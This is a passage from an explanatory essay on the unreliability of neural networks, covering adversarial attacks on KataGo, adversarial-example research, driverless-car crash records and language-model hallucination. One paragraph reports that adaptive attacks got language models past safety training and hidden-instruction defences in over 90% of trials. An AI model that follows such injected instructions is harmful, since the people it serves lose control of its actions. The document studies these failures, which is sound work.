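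In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the weights. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained another attacker against KataGo with the rule in place.

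This attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much the program searches ahead. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo at this setting is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

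The attacker was terrible at Go, even though it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. *Human games*, the project's record of matches against people, lists two games in which Tony Wang, a team member and novice player, beat the attacker by 65.5 and 36.5 points.

People could also use the attacker's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on an online Go server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a top human player would almost never lose to anyone. He also won six of nine games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo heavily since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of them had exploited the weakness.

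KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from ring positions, and later a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues tested the retrained program and two defences of their own by training new attackers against each. For the first defence, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, in case the convolutional network's focus on small neighbourhoods was causing the weakness.

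| Defence | Games lost to attackers already known | Games lost to new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | None to the original attacker | 56% at 65,536 visits (May 2024 version) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A low single-digit percentage | 42% at 65,536 visits; 81% at 512 visits to a cheaper attacker |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

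The defences did make attacks harder. An earlier version of KataGo, from December 2023, had practised from ring positions. It lost 65% of games to a new attacker when it searched 4,096 positions but only 27% when it searched 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary. The attacker in the second row used less than 5% as much computing as the program it beat, but it won only 4% of games once that program searched 4,096 positions. Still, no defence stopped a determined attacker, and none made the program as robust as a person. A human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

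A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post from the time of the first results, asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could remove or an endless supply of them. Later evidence falls somewhere in between. One new attack, unrelated to rings, got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing and won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it did worse against deeper search. Most of the other effective attacks were rings of a different size or with different stones inside. People hardly notice these differences, but each version beat a program that had been trained against the previous ones. KataGo seems to have learned many particular rings without learning the general idea.

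It is unclear why it fails to learn the idea. Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolutional networks as the cause, since their transformer had the same weakness. They suspected self-play, in which a program only plays opponents that choose moves exactly as it does. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, still attributed much of the weakness to the convolutional design. When they alternated convolutional and transformer layers, the estimated probability that the ring attack would succeed fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. Both networks they compared had learned from human games, so self-play can't be the whole explanation either.

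The latest result on defending Go programs, published by Ju and colleagues in conference proceedings in 2025, is encouraging but rests on 24 games from the original attacker. KataGo's earlier defences also did well against the original attacker, then lost to new attackers.

### A defect, a feature of the data, or an artefact

Researchers disagree about what these errors show. Some think they reveal a defect in the method. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that even excellent image classifiers had not learned the concepts behind the labels, and compared them to a Potemkin village, which looks fine from the usual road but turns out to be a façade when someone leaves it.

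Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT took a different view in their 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that images contain faint patterns that people can't see but that help predict the label, even on new images. A network trained only for accuracy tends to use these patterns, and adversarial examples work by altering them.

In their main experiment, they took photographs from ten categories, altered each one slightly so that a network would put it in a randomly chosen category, and relabelled it with that category. A picture that any person would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing. Only the invisible alterations connected the pictures to their new labels, so the alterations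 must have contained real information about the new categories.

This shows that some adversarial examples depend on real features of the data, but not that all of them do. Preetum Nakkiran replied in the journal *Distill* that he could construct adversarial examples that contained no such features. A new network trained on these learned nothing useful about ordinary images, so some adversarial examples seem to come from flaws in the network instead.

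The remaining view is that the errors are an artefact of hostile testing. Justin Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that few real attackers need to limit themselves to invisible changes. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, draw on it or choose another picture. If nobody will ever make invisible changes, the errors they cause may not matter much.

But a 2019 paper by Nic Ford, Gilmer and others found that adversarial examples are closely connected to ordinary errors. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of an image's 150,000 pixel values typically moves the image 0.1 × √150,000, or about 39 units, from the original. If the network gets 1% of such noisy images wrong, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat, the nearest error is only about 0.23 units from the original, because a 1% tail begins 2.33 standard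 deviations out. That is about 170 times closer than the typical noisy image. An attacker who finds this error has found the near edge of a region that random noise also reaches 1% of the time. Removing adversarial examples would therefore require networks to make almost no errors on noisy images.

The artefact view is most persuasive for invisible changes to pixels. It doesn't explain the errors of the X-ray network, which nobody attacked, and it is weak for Go, where the attacks used only legal moves that a person could play. The view that the data are responsible fits the X-rays very well but fits Go less well, because KataGo kept failing on rings after its developers had supplied many examples of them. The evidence is against the strong claim that the method is defective because networks can't represent a robust rule. It has not so far refuted the weaker claim that training for average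 performance doesn't reliably find such a rule, even when average performance is superhuman.

### Robustness research in 2025 and 2026

Networks have slowly become better at classifying adversarially altered images. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained one that correctly classified about 74% of such images in a standard ten-category test, where ordinary networks get nearly 100% of unaltered images right. They projected that larger networks and more data would raise this to about 90% at best, and that reaching that level would be impractical. They estimated that people would do no better, because some of the alterations change what a small picture appears to show.

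Making networks robust may also reduce their accuracy, which is the subject of *VanillaBench* (2026). *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that a network can resist attack without sorting things the way people do, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still treats adversarial examples as an unsolved problem. *PRBench* (2025) is a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, which concerns how often random small changes cause an error rather than whether a single harmful change exists. That is closer to what an engineer needs to know about accidents, but it offers little protection against an attacker who can choose the change.

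The same contest has moved to language models, where attackers write text that gets a model to ignore its safety training or follow instructions hidden in a document. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

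## 2016 to 2026: driverless cars and the measurement of rare failures

Driverless cars use networks similar to those in image classifiers and Go programs to turn the output of cameras and other sensors into a list of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and to predict where each will go. Unlike mistakes in a test of an image classifier or a Go program, mistakes on the road can injure people, and US regulators require companies to report the crashes. Driving therefore has an unusually good record of how deep learning's unreliability affects people, although the death rate is still very hard to measure.

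### How many miles are enough

American drivers kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Suppose a company's cars have a true death rate of r per mile, and deaths occur independently of each other. The probability that the cars drive n miles without killing anyone is then

P = e^(−rn)

To claim with 95% confidence that its death rate is below r, the company must drive so far that cars with a rate of r would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting P to 0.05 gives

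n = −ln 0.05 / r ≈ 3.0 / r

For the human rate, n is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used this figure in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, to argue that test-driving alone could not show that driverless cars were safe before they went on sale. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

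Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. A single death would raise the distance needed to show this to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

The formula also assumes that the system and its pattern of use stay the same throughout, as the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a passage quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). But companies keep updating their software. Strictly, each update restarts the count, unless the company assumes that the new version is no worse than the old one, which is part of what it wanted to prove.

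Injuries are more common than deaths, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only 3.9 million miles. Researchers therefore compare injuries first and hope that deaths follow the same pattern. Deaths may not follow it if a system has few ordinary crashes but some very bad ones.

Researchers also have to allow for failures that come in clusters. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when four companies' test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling by about 2% a month. After they allowed for more clustering than would be expected by chance, Waymo's trend was indistinguishable from zero, although Cruise and Pony AI still showed improvement.

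### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

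The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. The perception software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before settling mostly on "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the system was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

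But a car should stop for a bicycle too, so the larger problem was in the software that used these labels. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. It predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's limits on hard braking, but the software didn't detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

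The software then did nothing for a second. Uber had programmed this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking, and the supervisor got no warning while it lasted. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking couldn't, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking.

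The supervisor had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the impact. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its supervisors and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less when it is usually right. It found Arizona's oversight of testing insufficient too.

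Uber had relied on one person to catch every error its software made, a job that people do badly. After the crash, it made three changes that did not require a network better at recognising pedestrians. The software now kept an object's history when the label changed and braked hard even when it could not avoid a collision, and Uber left the Volvo's safety systems on.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

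On 2 October 2023, a car with no supervisor inside, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. He recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

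The woman was crossing against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver hit her at 21.7 miles per hour, throwing her in front of the Cruise car, and fled.

The Cruise car had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the woman was in its lane, because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected. The paths the software then predicted for the woman and the other car could have met, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. It stopped tracking her reliably about two seconds before the Cruise car hit her. Braking as soon as she re-entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided contact. The car commanded braking about half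 a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. It braked at all only because the software treated any unidentified object on the road ahead as a possible person.

The Cruise robotaxi stopped on top of the pedestrian. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, which led the car to pull over. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it set off for the side of the road and dragged her 20 feet. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that an error about the car's own location contributed. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them. The car might have dragged her up to 100 feet if another safety feature had not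 reacted to a slipping wheel and stopped it early.

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise crash, according to Koopman. The parts did what their designers intended, so testing each one against its specification might well have missed the danger. Cruise employees called such a crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over without their advice. Cruise first labelled the crash minor. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise briefed regulators and the press, but the company's written report to the federal government omitted it. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024) records that Cruise accepted a criminal charge for the false report and agreed to pay $500,000.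 The vehicle-safety regulator had already fined it $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. California suspended Cruise's permits, Cruise recalled 950 cars, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Cruise's chief executive had called the crash an "extremely rare event" to justify keeping the fleet on the road. It probably was rare, but most serious failures are rare in any system good enough to put on the road.

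### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla sells customers a driver assistance system, Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires them to keep watching the road. In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed a long investigation of Autopilot. It had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. The investigators examined 956 crashes, and InsideEVs reports that in one group of these, cars hit vehicles or obstacles that an attentive driver had time to avoid.

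An earlier stage of the investigation looked at crashes into emergency vehicles. The vehicles were visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, according to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*, but neither the driving system nor the person supervising it avoided them. In 11 crashes with suitable data, no driver took evasive action in the last two to five seconds, although the cars had registered hands on the wheel. Nine of the 11 cars gave no warning about attention until the last minute before the crash. Detecting hands on the wheel is a poor test of attention, and in older Teslas an orange jammed into the steering wheel could pass it.

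NHTSA blamed the design as well as the drivers. Tesla let drivers use the system very freely but had weak checks on whether they were paying attention, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars to strengthen the warnings. Quartz reports that NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked, partly because cars with the new software had crashed.

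These counts don't show whether Autopilot is more or less dangerous than unassisted driving, because they don't include the miles driven in comparable conditions. They are much better evidence of how the crashes happen.

Tesla's more ambitious product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also needs a watchful driver. It relies only on cameras, according to the regulator's statement in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In October 2024 the regulator began investigating crashes in glare, fog and dust. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) upgraded the investigation, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. It concerns the system's failure to detect when its view has become worse and to warn the driver, who needs to know when the cameras can't see.

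Tesla has updated the software, but the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* (2026) lists this investigation as one of three concurrent investigations of the product and reports that the regulator is concerned Tesla may be under-reporting similar crashes.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

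Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting every crash regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
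|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals come from a Poisson calculation on the number of crashes that treats the human benchmark as exact. The first interval is wide because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 58. The injury comparison is based on about 183 Waymo crashes, where the benchmark predicts 1,024.

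Waymo did this analysis itself, although it publishes the data and its researchers have put earlier versions through peer review. The best independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and excludes incidents that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

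Waymo's comparison with human drivers partly addresses the objection that the company chooses easy roads. It leaves out freeways for both and weights the human crash rates by where Waymo's cars drive, but it doesn't adjust for time of day, and the cities get little snow. Waymo's rates of injury crashes are similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, while the human rates are 6.71 and 1.95. Much of the difference between Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 71% reduction in Phoenix therefore comes from the human crash rates.

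The human injury figures also include an upward adjustment for unreported crashes, which official estimates put at about 32% of all injury crashes. Without the adjustment, Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

Critics can also object that the average driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo acknowledges that nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers. It cites a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out in collaboration with Waymo. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's service had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury than newer human-driven cars. The study answers the objection about old cars but does not fully answer the one about drunk drivers.

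The cars can also request information from remote staff in confusing situations. An outside audit found that Waymo's arrangements for this followed good industry practice. The safety figures measure the whole service, including the remote staff, so they don't show how much of the safety comes from deep learning.

Waymo's mileage is now very close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but this doesn't establish how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. Their figure applies only to a record with no deaths and an unchanged system, and it is based on a national death rate that includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes. It has instead simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who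 started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how well the simulation represents real traffic.

Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars in May 2025 because they could run into gates and chains, and about 3,000 in December 2025 because some had driven past stopped school buses. In early 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had slowed from about 17 to 6 miles per hour and that the child had minor injuries (The Verge, 2026). Accident investigators opened a case.

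The public can't make this comparison for other companies, because they have to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS thinks the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Making a safe system from unreliable parts

Engineers can make a system more reliable than its parts by adding parts that fail in different ways. Uber's test car had eleven cameras, eight radars and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Suppose cameras and lidar each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both fail together once in a million encounters. But if something defeats both sensors once in 10,000 encounters, they fail together at least 100 times as often. The Cruise car had a shared failure of this kind when a woman was underneath it. She was too close for the lidar to detect properly, and the software couldn't interpret what the camera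 showed. Pan and colleagues similarly warn against multiplying the reliabilities of AI agents in a team without evidence that the agents fail independently.

Maps reduce how much the networks have to infer. Uber's staff drove each route manually and recorded the kerbs, signs, traffic lights and buildings before its cars drove it autonomously. The system wouldn't start anywhere else. Uber also limited testing in Tempe to 45 miles per hour and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. Restrictions like these address distribution shift, because a network that can't cope with snow is much less dangerous in a car that never drives in it. The invoice office used the same approach when it sent all the handwritten invoices to a clerk.

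The last layer is a fallback stop, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Stopping is usually the safest response when a car can't handle a situation, but where and when it stops matters. Cruise had received heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this may have encouraged a design that moved cars out of the road too readily. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, and that it never move until it is known where everyone nearby is.

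Waymo's record is good evidence that a system built from unreliable parts can injure fewer people than human drivers do, at least on mapped city streets in mild weather. It doesn't show that the networks have become reliable on their own. The extra layers aren't enough by themselves either. Uber and Cruise had most of them, and their failures came largely from how the layers worked together. For example, Uber's tracker discarded its record of an object whenever the object's label changed, and a Cruise car began a safety manoeuvre before anyone had checked under it.

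This approach has been slow and restrictive. The Google project started in 2009, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that putting imperfect cars on the road, rather than waiting, might improve them sooner and save more lives overall, but that public anger over an early crash could stop the industry. Cruise's collapse shows that the concern about public anger was reasonable, although the company's concealment of the dragging probably did as much damage as the crash.

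Systems that rely on a human supervisor have spread much further than driverless ones. In early 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 cars in ten cities, according to the Verge, while the investigation of Tesla's camera-based system covered about 3 million cars.

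## 2019 to 2026: language models pass predicted limits and still invent facts

The networks in a driverless car do one job on streets that engineers have mapped, but people can type whatever they like into a language model. Nobody can therefore restrict it to the conditions it handles well, the way Uber kept its test cars out of the snow. Since 2019, critics have named many tasks that language models would never manage, and models have since managed most of them. The critics' complaint that models invent facts and state them with confidence has proved much more accurate.

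### Next-word prediction and scaling laws

A language model begins as a network that predicts the next word of a text (strictly the next token, which may be only part of a word). It gives every possible next word a probability, and its loss is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If p was 0.25, the loss is 1.39. If training raises p to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. To write something, the model picks a word according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This first stage of training is called pretraining. In post-training, developers then adjust the model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly.

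In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the average loss falls smoothly as developers spend more computing, C, on training, provided that the model and the body of text grow too:

average loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing lowers a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, by about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing (2²⁰). Such patterns became known as scaling laws, though they are only trends fitted to data. In 2022 a team at DeepMind added a minimum loss to the formula, because no model can predict text perfectly.

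Scaling laws gave companies a reason to spend heavily, since a bigger model was very likely to predict text better. But how well a model predicts text on average doesn't show which tasks it will be able to do or whether what it writes is true, so enthusiasts and critics were both guessing about those.

### Predictions that the method would stall

In January 2020 Marcus published tests of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before. He typed the start of a passage and let the model continue it. In one passage, six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2 put the total at seventeen. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had similar trouble getting it to add three and five, and argued in a 2020 paper that such sums were beyond any model trained purely on text. GPT-3 came out the same year with more than 100 times as many weights. Given a few examples to follow,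 it answered every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test correctly.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis soon found other failures. When they gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who accidentally adds a spoonful of grape juice to some cranberry juice, it had the person drink the mixture and die. Marcus and Davis accepted that rewording a passage often produced a sensible answer, but objected that nobody could tell beforehand which wording would work. They expected more data to make such models more fluent but not trustworthy. Current models handle the frogs and the juice easily, but answering the objection about consistency and predictability requires a different kind of evidence.

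In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained only on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, ChatGPT was answering such questions correctly. In 2023 LeCun offered a more general argument. If each word has a probability e of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n words stays on course with probability

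(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, a 500-word answer would be right only 0.7% of the time. But models now routinely write correct programs and proofs longer than this. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one, whereas models that write out their reasoning often go back and correct mistakes. LeCun also predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use models of this type.

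In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall," published in Nautilus in March 2022, Marcus suggested that scaling might already be close to diminishing returns, and that it was not solving the models' problems with truth. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and the much stronger GPT-4 a year after the essay. A milder version of the first claim is that enlarging pretraining alone would stop improving models. Bengio and colleagues find that gains increasingly come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, but that more pretraining still helps.

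The best-known criticism is a 2021 paper in which Bender, Timnit Gebru and others called language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that the models string words together according to how words tend to combine, without any reference to meaning.

| Prediction | About | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No model trained purely on text can do simple sums (Bender and Koller, 2020) | Tasks | Failed |
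| More data will not make models trustworthy (Marcus and Davis, 2020) | Errors | Borne out so far |
| Models produce word sequences without meaning (Bender, Gebru and others, 2021) | Neither | Undecided |
| Text cannot teach a model that objects move with a table (LeCun, 2022) | Tasks | Failed |
| Scaling is close to diminishing returns (Marcus, 2022) | Tasks | Failed |
| Scaling will not cure falsehoods (Marcus, 2022) | Errors | Borne out so far |
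| Long answers almost always go wrong (LeCun, 2023) | Errors | Failed |
| Nobody sensible will use these models in five years (LeCun, 2023) | Use | Undecided until 2028 |

The critics did badly at predicting which tasks language models would be unable to do, and fairly well at predicting that the models would keep making errors. The first kind of prediction is easier to refute, because a single model's success at a task disproves the claim that no model can do it. The claim that models will remain untrustworthy holds until the errors almost stop, so the critics deserve less credit for getting it right. That claim is still the more important one for anyone who has to rely on the models' answers.

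### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

Old test questions leak into training data, so new ones are better evidence of capability. FrontierMath is a collection of largely unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, the hardest of which, Tier 4, are at research level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (42 of 43 problems) in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

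The 5% and the 97.6% come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A faulty answer key can mark correct answers wrong, so these errors may explain part of the low score at launch, but they can't explain most of it. If 42% of the original 50 problems were faulty, 29 were sound, and the two or three that the best model solved would be at most about 10% of those. A bigger concern is that OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions, although Epoch withholds some.

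ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, depends much less on knowledge. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. The foundation treats this score as the one to compare with other models' scores.

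On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what information stays available to the model during a game. Because the model was the same, the 37-point difference shows how much a score can depend on the ordinary software around a network.

Even the lower figure is strong evidence against the view that deep learning succeeds only on questions close to its training data. But neither test measures reliability. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI capabilities were "jagged" and that leading systems could answer expert-level mathematics questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture.

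### What sceptics maintained in late 2026

The remaining sceptics mostly make claims that no test score could settle. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that claims about a model's capabilities extrapolate from a limited set of tests and are unsupported without a theory of how the system produces its results. She hypothesises instead that the systems model the distribution of word forms, and that the people testing them interpret the output as reasoning.

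Bender's warning about extrapolation is fair, as the pneumonia network that scored well on two hospitals' X-rays and worse on a third's shows. But her demand for a theory seems too strong. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin worked, and they prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone knew how. Modelling word forms is also evidently enough to solve new research problems if a system solves them that way.

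Some researchers think that progress will come from a different type of model. LeCun has started a company to build world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change instead of which word comes next. In *The AI Illusion* (2026), Pieraccini, who spent the 1990s promising that computers would soon hold spoken conversations, considers language models one of the most remarkable achievements in computing. But he expects other kinds of models to replace them eventually and solve many of their problems. That prediction is compatible with every result above and may well be right.

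### Why models invent facts

The most careful explanation of hallucination is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers, three of them at OpenAI. The paper shows that pretraining would produce false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

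Their argument compares generating statements with recognising valid ones. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random but plausible errors. Any language model can sort this pile, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are E possible errors, the sorting rule is to accept a statement when its probability is above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × sorting error − V/E − δ

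where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. Pretraining tends to keep it small, because a model whose probabilities were too high or too low overall could reduce its loss by rescaling them.

Suppose, for example, that a model has learned the format of dates but has no information about when a certain person was born, and that it always names a date. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the rule rejects them all, including the right one. The rule therefore misclassifies all the valid statements, which are half the pile, and the sorting error is 1/2. With V/E at 1/364 and δ at zero, the formula implies that at least 99.7% of the model's statements are false. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

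To estimate how many facts a model will lack in this way, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there exactly once. If many people appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and Turing's method puts the chance that the next birthday statement is about someone new at roughly 20%. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

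This theory doesn't explain every invented fact. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, yet models became notorious for inventing references to them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks storing titles less well than a database would. They give a similar explanation for why DeepSeek-V3, when asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters. A related model that spells the word out first counts correctly.

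The formula also doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Pretraining creates the tendency, and developers can then try to remove it in post-training.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues think developers often fail to stop models from inventing facts because of how they score answers. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but not lower it.

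Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is right with probability p expects to score

p − L(1 − p)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if the model's confidence, p, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, the expected score is 4p − 3, so answering helps only above 75% confidence. A model that is 80% confident gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% confident loses 0.2. With no penalty, answering helps at any confidence above zero.

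On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%. The company's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had ranked lower only because it declined more questions.

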